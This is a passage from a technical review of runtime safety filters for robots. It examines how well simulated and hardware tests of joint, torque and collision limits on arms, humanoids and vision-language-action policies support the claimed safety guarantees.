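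However, the bound describes the worst case. Some errors cancel out, and others make the robot safer. In collision tests on one wheeled robot, the simulated results matched the real ones.

### Adding the errors to the simulator

A simulator can use a different model from the filter's. Engineers can vary its masses, friction, delays and sensor noise from run to run, a practice called domain randomisation. This makes the simulated test more demanding and can reveal failures without risking a robot, such as a filter that breaks limits when the simulated legs are 5% heavier. A pass is harder to interpret, because an average over many simulators can still underestimate limit violations on the robot.

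As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, worked out how large this underestimate can be. They studied policies trained by reinforcement learning under a limit on total cost, where the robot incurs a cost each time it does something unsafe. Their bound is

C_real ≤ C_sim + (β L / (1 − β)) D

*C*_sim is the expected cost averaged over the randomised simulators. The discount factor β, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. *L* limits how sharply the expected future cost can change with the robot's state. *D* is the average distance between the next state the simulators predict and the one the real robot reaches. With β = 0.99, the factor β/(1 − β) is 99, so a small error at each step can greatly change the total cost. If *D* is greater than zero, a policy can meet the cost limit in simulation but exceed it on the robot.

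The bound does not rule out such an outcome, and the same paper constructs a case where it happens. In a version with numbers filled in, a policy can choose a rewarding action or a cautious one. In every simulator, the rewarding action leads to a costly state 55% of the time and the cautious action 50% of the time. On the real system, the figures are 60% and 55%. If the limit corresponds to 55%, the rewarding action is acceptable in every simulator but not in reality. Every simulator underestimates both figures by only five percentage points, but averaging the simulators does not help because they all err in the same direction.

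The team then tested policies on two real robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow walking commands. On the Go1, the policy incurred a cost at every step in which any joint entered the outermost 25% of its range. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, over five trials with the car and ten with the Go1.

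SPiDR is a training method that adds a penalty wherever the randomised simulators predict different next states for the robot. Policies trained with it stayed within the cost limit on both robots, and on the Go1 they walked about as well as the others. However, the penalty cannot reflect an error that all the simulators share, and the safety proof assumes that the real robot behaves much like the randomised average. The team also used the real robots to set the penalty, starting high and lowering it until the measured cost came close to the limit. The first deployment can be safe if the initial penalty is large enough, but choosing it requires some idea of how accurate the simulator is.

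Randomising over a wider range may not solve the problem either. In a further test, As and colleagues used a second, more detailed simulator in place of the real car. It included the forces between tyres and ground, which the training simulator left out. They widened the range of the throttle parameter in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but this did not add the missing tyre forces, and the policy still broke the constraint.

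These results concern trained policies. A runtime filter has an advantage over them because it measures the robot's state at every step and corrects towards the limit. Its overshoot bound therefore stays the same however long the robot runs, whereas in SPiDR's bound the errors of many steps add up. But testing either a policy or a filter with domain randomisation covers only the errors that someone thought to vary.

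*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which teams programmed a seven-joint Kuka arm to play air hockey. The teams developed their controllers in an ideal simulator, but the organisers scored them in a deliberately altered one to try to predict real performance. The altered simulator had a different arm model, noisy observations, disturbances to the puck and moments when the system lost track of it. Controllers received penalty points for breaking limits on joint position, joint speed, mallet position and computing time.

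The scoring was fairly lenient. A controller could collect 500 penalty points over 1,000 runs of a task and still count as "deployable". A run that broke a joint position limit added two points, so a deployable controller could have broken one in a quarter of its runs. The listed joint constraints also applied to commanded positions and speeds, so a joint that overshot a permitted command would not have broken them.

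The organisers then ran the top three teams' controllers on real arms, and every team did considerably worse than in simulation. The real system had a delay of about 40 milliseconds, during which a joint moving at the highest speed the rules allowed, 2.36 rad/s, travels 0.09 rad. According to Liu and colleagues, motions that were reasonable in simulation could become unsafe under these conditions. They added a safety layer that checked whether each command would drive the mallet into the table or its edges, and whether the arm could reach the requested speed and acceleration. The layer also corrected the mallet's height, though it could not correct large errors. A gas spring and a foam core softened the mallet's contact with the table.

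Late commands also needed special handling. The controllers sent a command every 20 milliseconds, and for each one the system planned 100 milliseconds of motion, the last 80 at constant speed. If the next command arrived late, the arm kept moving smoothly, but an arm heading towards a limit would also have kept moving towards it.

The challenge has clear weaknesses as evidence about safety. The account of the real matches doesn't report how often joint limits were broken, and some of the drop in performance may have come from the safety layer, since it changed the controllers' commands. Liu and colleagues view their simulator more favourably, writing that it "closely predicts" what to expect on the real robots. It may have predicted which controller would do best, but not how well each would do. The winner in simulation also did best on the real arms, although the organisers recorded only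 two full games there.

The analysis of the altered simulator is another reason not to overemphasize model error. Changing the arm model had little effect on the controllers' success rate, because the feedback loop that tracked the planned motion corrected most of the difference. Losing track of the puck and disturbing its motion had much larger effects. A safety filter benefits from feedback in the same way. However, the analysis measured task success, and an arm can hit the puck correctly even if one of its joints briefly exceeds a limit.

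More recent work tries to make the safety guarantee independent of the simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) starts from a baseline policy that already runs safely on the real system. Its method, Dejavu, trains a new policy in simulation and then estimates that policy's real cost from recordings of the baseline. If the new policy would choose a recorded action with 30% probability and the baseline chose it with 20%, that step receives a weight of 1.5. Dejavu multiplies these weights over the steps of a run. It replaces the old policy only when an upper confidence bound on the new policy's cost is below the limit. A poor simulator therefore produces policies that need more real data to pass, or never pass, but it does not weaken the guarantee.

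The guarantee also covers repeated updates. In the experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a total probability of 10% that at least one policy they deployed would exceed the cost limit. The method stayed within that 10% in three benchmarks with 20 training runs each. All three used a second simulator in place of the real system, so nobody has yet shown how much data a robot would need. The weights multiply across steps, so they can become very large over long runs. Ten steps with a weight of 1.5 give about 58. The method also assumes that the real system's behaviour does not change over time, but wear in a robot's joints would change it.

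Dejavu limits the expected total cost, which still allows individual violations. It could plausibly test a new policy under an existing filter by treating the filter as part of the robot. Testing a new filter would be harder, because the recordings would show how the robot behaves under the old one.

### Moving the boundary inwards

Wider margins are a simpler remedy. In the worked example, moving the filter's boundary 0.04 rad inside the true limit would cover both the model error and the delay. The joint could still cross the filter's boundary, but it would stop before the true limit. This works if the errors have a known upper bound and the QP remains feasible. A simulator that shares the filter's model gives an error of zero, so the bound has to be measured on the robot.

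Safety margins reduce the robot's range of motion. A joint with 1 rad of travel loses 8% of it if the filter keeps 0.04 rad clear at each end. If *d* is 10 rad/s² instead of 2, the model error alone requires 0.1 rad at each end, or a fifth of the travel. A policy trained to use the full range will also trigger the filter more often. Margins can also conflict. For example, a forearm with 5 cm of clearance on each side cannot satisfy a 6 cm margin on both.

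The race car team tried a version of this remedy by training policies under stricter cost limits than the one that applied on the track, including a limit of zero. This lowered the cost on the real car, but not enough to meet the original limit. At zero, the training algorithm could not find a policy that satisfied the constraint. As and colleagues add that tightening the limit uniformly is too cautious in states where the simulator is accurate. The same objection applies to a filter's fixed margin, although that margin is a distance or an angle rather than a cost. A margin large enough to cover the moment when a foot lands also restricts the leg while the foot is in the air.

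A margin that varies with the robot's state wastes less of the joint's range than a fixed one. For the example joint, the filter could keep 0.02 rad for model error and add 0.02 seconds times the joint's speed for delay. The total is 0.04 rad at 1 rad/s but only 0.024 rad at 0.2 rad/s. Neither kind of margin helps with errors that have no useful upper bound, such as those from a hard fall or a long loss of sensor data, so the system needs a fallback for them.

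### When the hardware test is too gentle

Hardware tests can also overstate safety, because researchers avoid conditions that might break the robot. Muraccioli and colleagues tested walking at aggressive speeds and on uneven ground only in simulation, with 200 trials per controller, partly because of the risk to the H1. On the real robot, they ran each controller for about a minute with a commanded velocity of zero, and the policy made the robot drift slowly instead of standing still.

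The comparison of simulated and real violations is still fair, because both robots received the same gentle command. However, that command limits what the hardware results can show. The filter prevented every breach of the H1's joint position limits during that minute, but a drifting robot is less likely to reach those limits than one walking fast. The hardware runs also did not test either fallback, because the QP stayed feasible throughout.

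Simulated and hardware results can therefore both look good while leaving the same situation untested. For the H1, that situation is a hard landing on rough ground, where the model error is probably largest and the QP is most likely to be infeasible. The H1 was tested on rough ground only in simulation, which did not include the real robot's model error.

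## Hardware tests of joint, torque and self-collision limits

A hardware run tests a filter on a given constraint only if the policy would break that constraint without the filter. Muraccioli and colleagues ran both robots with and without a filter, so their results show which limits the policies would break without one. On the Kinova arm, this was one joint's position limit. On the H1 humanoid, the policies mostly broke torque limits and sometimes joint speed limits, but they rarely broke position limits and never caused a self-collision violation.

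### The Kinova arm

The arm ran a publicly available policy trained without any safety constraints to move the gripper to a target. The filter enforced the manufacturer's limits on joint position, velocity and torque, and kept the arm's links from hitting each other.

The first experiment tested whether the filter interferes with a well-behaved policy. The arm moved between two targets 200 mm apart for ten cycles, pausing for five seconds at each target. An arm never repeats a motion exactly, so the team averaged the unfiltered policy's path over all cycles and measured how far the arm strayed from that average under each controller. With either version of the filter, it strayed about as far as it did without one, both in motion and at rest.

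A statistical test found no significant difference between the filtered and unfiltered runs, but a test on ten cycles can easily miss a real difference. The team therefore added a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any deterioration is smaller than a chosen margin. It ruled out an extra deviation of more than 0.5 mm. The comparison is also slightly biased against the filter, because the reference path is the average of the unfiltered policy's runs. If the ten cycles vary independently, a second controller with the same scatter would appear about 10% less precise.

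The unfiltered policy broke no limits during these motions, so the experiment shows that the filter does little harm but not that it protects the arm. It also cannot distinguish the two versions of the filter, because they are identical when no constraint is active.

In the second experiment, which changed the starting pose, the firmware stopped the unfiltered arm, but both versions of the filter kept joint 4 within range. This is good evidence that the position constraint works, because the same policy failed from the same pose without the filter. The firmware also applied its own threshold, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers count violations.

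However, the experiment used only one alternative pose, and Muraccioli and colleagues do not say how often they repeated the run or whether the filtered arm reached its target. They add that the filter prevented a collision, but they plot the angle of joint 4, and keeping that angle in range may have been enough to avoid the collision. The run is therefore weak evidence for the separate self-collision constraint.

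### The H1 humanoid

The H1's walking policy moved only the legs, while the arms and torso stayed still. Its training penalised contact between the ankles and breaches of the joint position and torque limits. The filter enforced the same limits and added others on joint velocity and on collisions between the robot's other parts. Any improvement in position or torque is therefore in addition to the effect of safety training, whereas the filter was the only protection against excessive joint velocity.

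The manufacturer's model had an error of more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues reduced this error before the tests by adding known masses to the model. They checked the result by running the joints with weak position control, which lets a joint sag visibly if its limb is heavier than the model assumes. They describe the corrected model as closer but still imperfect, and they do not give the remaining error. Because they corrected much of the error first, their results do not prove that the filter tolerates a 10% error in mass.

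They then ran three controllers for about a minute each, on the robot and in the simulator. The first was the policy alone. The second added the Torque Task filter, which changes the policy's torque as little as possible, and the third added the Forward Dynamics Task filter, which changes the resulting acceleration as little as possible. The table gives violations per second and leaves out the filtered runs in the simulator, where every entry was zero.

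| Constraint | No filter, simulator | No filter, robot | Torque Task, robot | Forward Dynamics Task, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Muraccioli and colleagues report that total violations fell by 92% in the Torque Task, from 10.04 to 0.80 per second, and by 87% in the Forward Dynamics Task. Both percentages combine four constraints, and the filter's effect varied widely among them.

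**Torque.** The Torque Task removed 9.24 violations per second, of which 8.97 were torque violations. A much simpler program could have removed these by capping each joint's torque at its limit. If capping had left the other violations unchanged, the total would have fallen from 10.04 to 1.07, a reduction of 89%. But capping might have changed them, since a joint with less torque may brake too late or accelerate less. Only a hardware run with capped torque could settle this, and the team tested capped torque only in simulation. They describe it as the baseline one could actually deploy on hardware, so its absence from the hardware comparison is more surprising.

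Muraccioli and colleagues also do not say whether the torque row is based on the torque the software requested or on an estimate of what the motors produced. If it is based on the requested torque, the filter's zero follows from its design whenever the QP has a solution.

**Velocity** was the only constraint that the filtered robot still broke. The violation rate was 1.05 per second without a filter, 0.80 with the Torque Task and 1.32 with the Forward Dynamics Task. In a one-minute run, these rates correspond to about 63, 48 and 79 violations. Even if violations were independent, two such counts would often differ by ten or more by chance. Violations caused by foot impacts probably come in bursts, which adds to the variation. With one run per controller, neither the decrease nor the increase is clear evidence of an effect.

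A real increase would still be plausible. The Forward Dynamics Task made much larger corrections on the robot than in simulation, with the combined change in torque across the joints peaking at 273 N·m, compared with 123 N·m. For the Torque Task, the peaks were 39 N·m on the robot and 27 N·m in simulation. A large correction based on an imperfect model could push a joint over its speed limit instead of keeping it below.

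The table doesn't report how far the joints exceeded the speed limit, so these violations could be 1% over or 50% over. It therefore cannot confirm the robustness bound, which restricts how far a joint may exceed its limit but not how often.

Without the filter, the H1 violated its position limits 0.02 times per second, or roughly once in the whole minute. The filter reduced this to zero, which could easily be luck. The single shutdown on the Kinova is more convincing than the H1 figures, because the arm was clearly heading past its position limit.

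Without the filter, the robot never broke the self-collision constraint, so the H1 runs didn't test whether the filter could enforce it. The robot's arms were still and its feet drifted slowly, so it had few chances to hit itself, and the policy had already learned to keep its ankles apart.

The comparison with simulation depends on the first column. In the simulator, the unfiltered policy broke only the torque limits, so the filter can't be credited with the filtered run's zero violations for velocity, position and self-collision. On the robot, the unfiltered policy also exceeded the velocity limits, which the simulator did not reproduce, so the velocity violations there did not originate with the filter.

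Muraccioli and colleagues do not say whether they count a long violation once or once for every control step it lasts. The zeros in the torque row would be the same either way, but the order of the three velocity rates might change.

### What the team tested only in simulation

The more demanding tests took place only in simulation because they required many runs and put the hardware at risk. Every controller was tested from the same 200 randomly chosen starting conditions. A run ended when the robot fell or broke a safety limit, or after 60 seconds.

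In one test, the robot walked on flat ground at high speed, with a policy trained to keep a smaller gap between its ankles. Of 200 runs without a filter, 84% ended with a joint past its limit and 16% (32 runs) with a self-collision. The median run lasted 2.59 seconds. Capping the torque made no difference. With a filter, no run ended in a violation, and the median rose to 2.96 seconds for the Forward Dynamics Task and 3.10 seconds for the Torque Task. The self-collisions in the unfiltered runs show that this test challenged the self-collision constraint, which neither hardware experiment clearly did.

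The filtered robot survived longer because it avoided shutdowns, not because it balanced better. All the filtered runs still ended in a fall, and when the team ran the unfiltered policy without stopping it for safety violations, it stayed up about as long. The filter is still useful for a robot whose firmware shuts it down at a joint limit. Since every filtered run ended in a fall, 200 runs with each of the two filters would have meant 400 falls, which explains the concern about hardware.

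The other test used uneven ground made of randomly tilted blocks. Median survival was 10 to 11 seconds with every controller. Without a filter, 79% of runs ended with a joint violation, whereas with one, 42–53% ended in a fall. The only runs to last the full 60 seconds used the second fallback, which returns to the policy's own capped torque. About half the runs with the damping fallback didn't end in a fall, so they must have ended with a violation. The filter's perfect record in simulation therefore applies only to flat ground. Infeasibility may have caused some of the violations on uneven ground, and late estimates of the ground's push may have caused others.

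The choice of fallback made little difference to survival time, which is how long the robot stayed up. Median differences between paired runs were below 0.35 seconds, and the confidence intervals excluded a difference of more than two seconds. The two fallbacks could still differ in how far they let a joint go past its limit, which survival time does not measure.

### Whether earlier filters had hardware tests

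At least two earlier lines of work, which Muraccioli and colleagues do not cite, applied constraints such as joint limits and collisions to real arms. Their claim that notable earlier filters lacked hardware tests of such constraints is therefore too strong as a general statement.

The clearest counterexample is *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), which used a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. At every control step, a QP replaced the neural network's proposed joint movement with the closest one that satisfied 56 constraints. Thirty-six were upper and lower limits on each joint's position, velocity and torque, and the other 20 covered collisions, including those between parts of the robot. *OptLayer* is a runtime filter in the same sense as the one on the H1, and it combined the same types of constraint.

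Its collision rule closely resembles the first stage of a CBF condition. Once two bodies come within a set distance, their permitted closing speed shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. The joint position rule is cruder, since it requires only that the next position be within range. A joint could therefore reach its limit at 1 rad/s and have to stop within one control step of 0.1 seconds. That takes a deceleration of 10 rad/s², and the QP has no solution if the motor cannot provide it.

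The hardware evidence consists mostly of demonstrations. An unfiltered policy reached a target behind a balloon but knocked the balloon down, while the filtered one reached the target without touching the balloon. The filtered arm also followed a target carried by a toy train and moved away when someone brought an obstacle close. In the longest test, the real arm spent six hours learning a simpler reaching task and never hit the cake that served as the obstacle. Pham and colleagues do not report the number of attempts. If each took ten seconds, as in their simulated task, and each reset took another ten, the arm would have made about a thousand.

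Unlike the H1 experiment, the balloon comparison used two policies with different training. The filter was active while the second policy learned as well as during the test, so the improvement could come from the training, the filter or both. There was also no unfiltered run with the cake. More importantly for joint limits, Pham and colleagues report no joint angles, speeds or torques measured on the real arm. The filter enforced those limits on hardware, but the published results cover only collisions.

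In *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, Kiemel and Kröger (2020) describe software that calculates, for each joint, the range of accelerations that still allow it to stay within its limits at every later step. The limits cover position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the software maps onto that range, so −1 means the lowest safe acceleration and 1 the highest.

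This calculation runs while the robot operates, but it isn't quite a filter. The network never issues an unsafe command for the software to correct, and its outputs have meaning only through the mapping. Muraccioli and colleagues added their method to a finished policy that outputs joint angles, but an engineer could not do that with this one.

Kiemel and Kröger simulated a seven-joint KUKA iiwa with the task of moving all its joints as fast as possible, which keeps them close to their limits. None of 1,000 runs broke a limit with a network that acted 240 times a second, and none of another 1,000 did at 20 times a second. When they instead trained networks with penalties for violations, between 1.2% and 52.7% of runs contained at least one violation. They also transferred a policy from simulation to a real robot. The guarantee covers only the planned motion, which a separate controller makes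 the joints follow. The joints' actual positions include any error in following the plan, so tests on a real arm need to check the measured angles.

In their comparison, an existing motion library kept a joint within its limits at 300 decisions a second, but at ten a second the joint exceeded both its position and velocity limits. The library is designed on the assumption that acceleration can be adjusted continuously, so the result is relevant to any filter that runs slowly.

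*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) describes a second method by the same researchers, a genuine runtime filter that also covers torque and collisions. The software adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of the policy's next short motion and simulates both. If the simulation predicts no collision and no excessive torque, the robot carries out the motion. Otherwise, it follows the braking manoeuvre that passed the previous check. This is similar to the model predictive shielding described earlier.

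The simulated tests included systems with up to four arms and more than 30 joints. The hardware experiments used a single KUKA iiwa with a table, a monitor and four virtual walls around it, and their stated purpose was to show that the computation runs in real time. That is necessary for safety, but it doesn't show that the real torque stays within its limits, because the check relies on simulated torque. Kiemel and Kröger acknowledge this and suggest measuring the arm's mass properties more accurately or setting the torque limits below the manufacturer's.

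*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), which Muraccioli and colleagues cite, tests its method on a seven-joint arm that plays air hockey with position limits on each joint. The method restricts the policy's actions to directions of motion that satisfy the constraints. The policy chooses joint velocities 50 times a second, and the software smooths them and converts them into torque commands at 1,000 Hz. As with the 2020 method of Kiemel and Kröger, the restriction is part of the policy's action space from the start of training. It also acts at runtime, but it does not correct the commands of a policy trained without it.

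*Bridging the gap between Learning-to-plan, Motion Primitives and Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also includes a real air hockey task with limits on joint position and velocity. The policy plans its motion from the robot's initial state, so the experiment is evidence that a learned planner can work with joint limits on hardware, but not evidence about a filter that checks each command.

Muraccioli and colleagues' claim fits some other work better. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested a runtime filter for collisions with objects, but not for joint limits, on a Unitree G1, a humanoid that is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 40 kg. The filter adjusts the walking velocity command sent to the policy, which still chooses the joint movements. It treats the robot as a single moving body that must stay clear of obstacles, so it cannot detect a knee exceeding its torque limit. In tests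 with one obstacle, the robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal when it used an ordinary CBF filter, and passed without contact when it used SHIELD. The paper does not state the number of runs.

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), a filter trained in simulation kept a real soft robotic limb within a set region. The filter constrained the limb's own position, but a soft limb bends along its length and has no rigid joints with end stops.

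*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) adds joint limits, self-collision avoidance and balance constraints to an already trained G1 policy, which is very close to what Muraccioli and colleagues did with the H1. Its abstract describes the robot as simulated, but *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a later study of a humanoid with a runtime filter, lists the method as tested both in simulation and on hardware. A later version of the first paper may have added the hardware runs. The filter that Römer and colleagues ran on their Franka arm also plans each motion within limits on joint position, speed, acceleration and jerk. These limits were active on the real arm, but the experiments measured contact with people and task success rather than testing the limits themselves.

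Many researchers have run filters or similar methods with joint limits on real robots, but having a limit active in the software does not show how well it worked. The H1 experiment reports position, velocity, torque and self-collision results separately, and it compares the same policy with and without the filter on the same robot. OptLayer and SHIELD report no such figures for joint limits. This comparison is the study's main contribution to the hardware evidence, although it rests on about three minutes of walking, one minute for each controller.

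## Hardware tests of collisions with objects and people

An encoder measures how close a joint is to its fixed end stop, but it can't locate a glass on a table. Before a filter can keep the arm away from the glass, software has to recognise the glass as an obstacle, measure its position and shape, and track it if it moves. An error in any of these steps puts the filter's constraint in the wrong place, and the arm can then hit the glass even though every condition in the QP holds. The filter's log contains distances to the estimated position of the glass, so a hardware test needs a separate record of what happened to the real glass.

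### From a camera image to a constraint

Agarwal's filter for VLA policies handles these steps with separate programs. At the start of a run, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, names the obstacle the robot should not touch. A detector finds that object in each camera view. The software collects depth readings from that part of the image, discards outliers and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest.

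The filter maintains a plane touching each of the five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm, and the barrier function *h* is the distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. As long as *h* is positive, the plane separates the two bodies, so they cannot overlap. A single QP contains all five conditions and tilts the planes from step to step so that the arm can move around the obstacle.

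If the obstacle moves, the software measures its shift in the image using optical flow, a method that follows small patches of pixels from one image to the next. It then moves the ellipsoid without changing its size or orientation. Because the tracker uses a single camera view, it assumes that the obstacle stays at its original height. The tracker is therefore better suited to a bottle that slides across a table than to one that someone lifts or tips over.

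The CBF guarantee does not cover a moving obstacle, so Agarwal treats any reduction in collisions as an empirical result. The filter still passes the nominal command through when the QP is infeasible. This probably happens most often close to the obstacle, where an unfiltered command is most dangerous, but Agarwal does not report how often it happened.

### Two ways to count a collision

The simulated tests used a Franka Panda arm and π0.5, a publicly available VLA policy. In six test conditions, the obstacle stood still, circled, moved back and forth, or slid 50, 150 or 300 mm away. Moving obstacles travelled at 50 mm per second, and each controller had 624 runs per condition.

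On average, the filter lowered the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. Task success fell only slightly, from 62.93% to 61.38%, although the statistical test could not rule out a loss of more than three percentage points. Safe-success, the share of runs in which the robot completes the task without a collision, rose from 29.35% to 50.43%. This measure is useful because a filter that never let the arm move would cause no collisions, and the unfiltered policy had a collision in more than half of the runs in which it completed the task.

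These rates use the collision criterion from SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO along with a filter called AEGIS. A run counts as a collision if the obstacle's displacement, summed over the three axes, exceeds 1 mm. For a moving obstacle, the simulator subtracts the planned motion. Agarwal also recorded whether the robot touched the obstacle. He also tested two earlier filters: AEGIS, which protects only the gripper, and OSCBF, which filters joint torques. The table gives the share of runs with a collision under each criterion.

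| Controller | Obstacle displaced by more than 1 mm | Displaced, with recorded robot contact |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.62% | 53.85% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% |
| Five-ellipsoid filter | 27.27% | 13.17% |

Requiring contact with the robot lowers every rate but leaves the ranking unchanged. It also increases the five-ellipsoid filter's apparent reduction from 58% to 76%. The robot made contact in 82% of the runs with a displaced obstacle when there was no filter, and in 48% with the filter. In the other runs, something else must have moved the obstacle, possibly an object in the gripper or one that the arm had pushed.

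The better criterion depends on the harm one wants to prevent. A carried bowl can knock over and break a glass as easily as the gripper can, but a count of robot contacts can miss collisions with the bowl. The displacement criterion includes them, but treats a 2 mm nudge the same as a broken glass. How far the object moves also matters. In scenes with a stationary obstacle, the unfiltered policy displaced it by a median of 147.7 mm, compared with 32.5 mm in the collisions that remained with the five-ellipsoid filter on. On a real table, an observer can usually see a contact, but a 1 mm displacement is hard to measure without precise tracking.

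Simulated contacts can also be false. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) explain that their simulator uses simplified collision shapes that can extend beyond an object's visible surface, so it may register a contact where there is a visible gap. By their test, 89% of the unfiltered policy's collisions were real, compared with only 41% of those with their filter. A filtered arm often passes close to an obstacle without touching it, so false contacts inflate its collision rate more than the unfiltered policy's.

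### Where the remaining collisions come from

Agarwal replaced parts of the perception software with exact data from the simulator to find out which errors caused collisions. These tests used the condition in which the obstacle slides 300 mm away.

| Information about the obstacle | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| Estimate frozen at the start | 30.29% |
| Detected shape, tracked by optical flow | 22.44% |
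| Detected shape, true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% |

Errors in the detected shape and position added 1.76 percentage points to the collision rate, and tracking errors added 2.25. The other 18.43 points, about four-fifths of the complete system's collisions, remained even when the filter had exact information about the obstacle, so better cameras alone would not prevent them.

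The study does not break down the remaining collisions. Some could come from the gaps already described, such as the unprotected elbow and the missing velocity term. An object in the gripper has no ellipsoid either. The filter also uses the gripper's motion to predict how the wrist and forearm will move, but the simulated arm can move them differently.

Hu and colleagues attribute AEGIS's remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, such as identifying the wrong obstacle or deleting too many of its depth readings. They also acknowledge that unprotected parts of the arm sometimes collide. Results from the five-ellipsoid filter, which builds on AEGIS, suggest that perception is a smaller part of the problem, at least once the filter tracks the obstacle.

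The frozen estimate in the table used a different text prompt for the detector, which makes that comparison less exact. A separate test kept the prompt the same and varied only how often the software updated the obstacle's position. Collisions occurred in 22.76% to 24.84% of runs with updates every 1 to 20 control steps, and in 28.37% with updates every 40 steps. At 20 steps a second, the obstacle moves 12.5 mm in five steps and 100 mm in 40. Updating more often than every five steps didn't help, probably because the estimated centre was already wrong by almost 50 mm.

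The effect of a position error depends on how the error arises. When Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid by 50 mm while the obstacle stayed still, the filter kept 72.6% of its benefit. It kept only 27.6% when the obstacle moved 50 mm away from a frozen ellipsoid. A test that adds artificial errors to the estimate may therefore understate the danger of losing track of a real object.

Running the detector again at fixed intervals was no better than freezing the estimate. To avoid switching to the wrong object, the software accepted a new position only if it was within 50 mm of the last accepted one. Once the obstacle had moved farther than that, this rule also rejected correct detections. The software accepted at least one new position in only 184 of 624 runs.

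In the most worrying error, which occurred in six of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but incorrect name, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.44%, the same as with a correct name. In such a run, the log can record every constraint as satisfied even though the arm knocked over the object it was supposed to avoid.

Extending the protection from the gripper to the wrist and forearm also has a drawback. In scenes with a stationary obstacle, it lowered the collision rate from 31.31% to 25.19%, but the robot avoided the obstacle and still failed its task in 21.94% of runs, compared with 1.50% without a filter.

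### The test on a real arm

Agarwal ran the hardware test on an SO-101, a small, low-cost robot arm. The four tasks included putting a sugar cube in a cup. A person carried an obstacle, either a bottle or a box, across the arm's path. Each controller attempted each task four times, for a total of 16 runs per controller. An observer judged whether the object reached its target and whether the arm touched the obstacle.

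| Outcome | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Arm touched the obstacle | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Robot completed the task | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The 11 contacts without a filter show that the obstacle was in the way, so the test challenged the filter. The study doesn't report a safe-success rate for these runs, but the totals limit what it could be. With the filter, at most three of the 11 completed runs could have included a contact, so at least eight were safe successes. Without the filter, only five runs were free of contact, so at most five were safe successes. The filtered runs therefore had more safe successes in this sample, however the contacts were distributed. Sixteen runs still leave considerable uncertainty about the true rates, which a later section calculates.

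The filter reduced contact by 73% on hardware and 76% in simulation. The agreement is encouraging, but it could be a coincidence because the two tests used different arms, tasks and obstacle movements. A person carried the obstacle in the hardware test and could not repeat the same movement exactly. If the obstacle moved more slowly or stayed further away in the filtered runs, the filter would look better than it is. Agarwal cites the hand-carried obstacle and the small number of runs as reasons for not applying the statistical tests used in simulation. A motorised slide could repeat the movement, and an observer who did not know which controller was running would remove another possible bias.

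### Other filters for VLA policies

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a real Franka Panda in two tasks, each with two arrangements of obstacles. They report that the unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and the filtered one avoided them, but they show the comparison on video and give no counts. In simulation, the filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%.

AEGIS measures the obstacle only once, at the start of a run, which seriously limits it when the obstacle moves. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to SafeLIBERO that cross the scene in 1.5 seconds. Without a filter, an average of 76% of runs across four groups of simulated tasks had a collision. A filter that used a fixed obstacle position lowered this only to 71%, even though the simulator gave it the correct starting position. Their own filter, KNOWS, updates positions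 at every step and lowered the rate to 27%. A fixed estimate was more useful in Agarwal's tests, probably because the obstacle there took six seconds to travel 300 mm.

KNOWS also does not require obstacles to be named. It identifies the object the robot is reaching for from the VLA policy's attention weights, which indicate the parts of the image that most influence the policy's output, and treats every other object as an obstacle. If no safe command exists, KNOWS makes an emergency stop instead of passing the nominal command through. This prevents collisions with stationary obstacles, but a moving obstacle can still hit the stopped arm.

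Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, VLPSA, protects the whole arm without fitting a shape to each obstacle. It divides the workspace into small cells, uses depth sensors to mark the occupied ones, and solves Poisson's equation over the free space. The solution is zero on every surface and positive away from it, so it can serve as a barrier function for any number of obstacles. Each of several hundred points on the arm adds a constraint to the QP. When the gripper picks up an object, the software adds points on that object too.

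In simulation, VLPSA raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%. Without the points on the held object, the share was 76.7%, so carried objects were involved in many of the collisions. A rerun of AEGIS avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs, but its safe-success rate was slightly higher than VLPSA's, 54.4% compared with 52.1%, because it completed more tasks. When Wilkinson and colleagues used the original 1 mm criterion instead of their stricter check for real contacts, VLPSA had the slightly higher rate. Both differences were within the statistical uncertainty, but the choice of criterion can change which filter ranks first.

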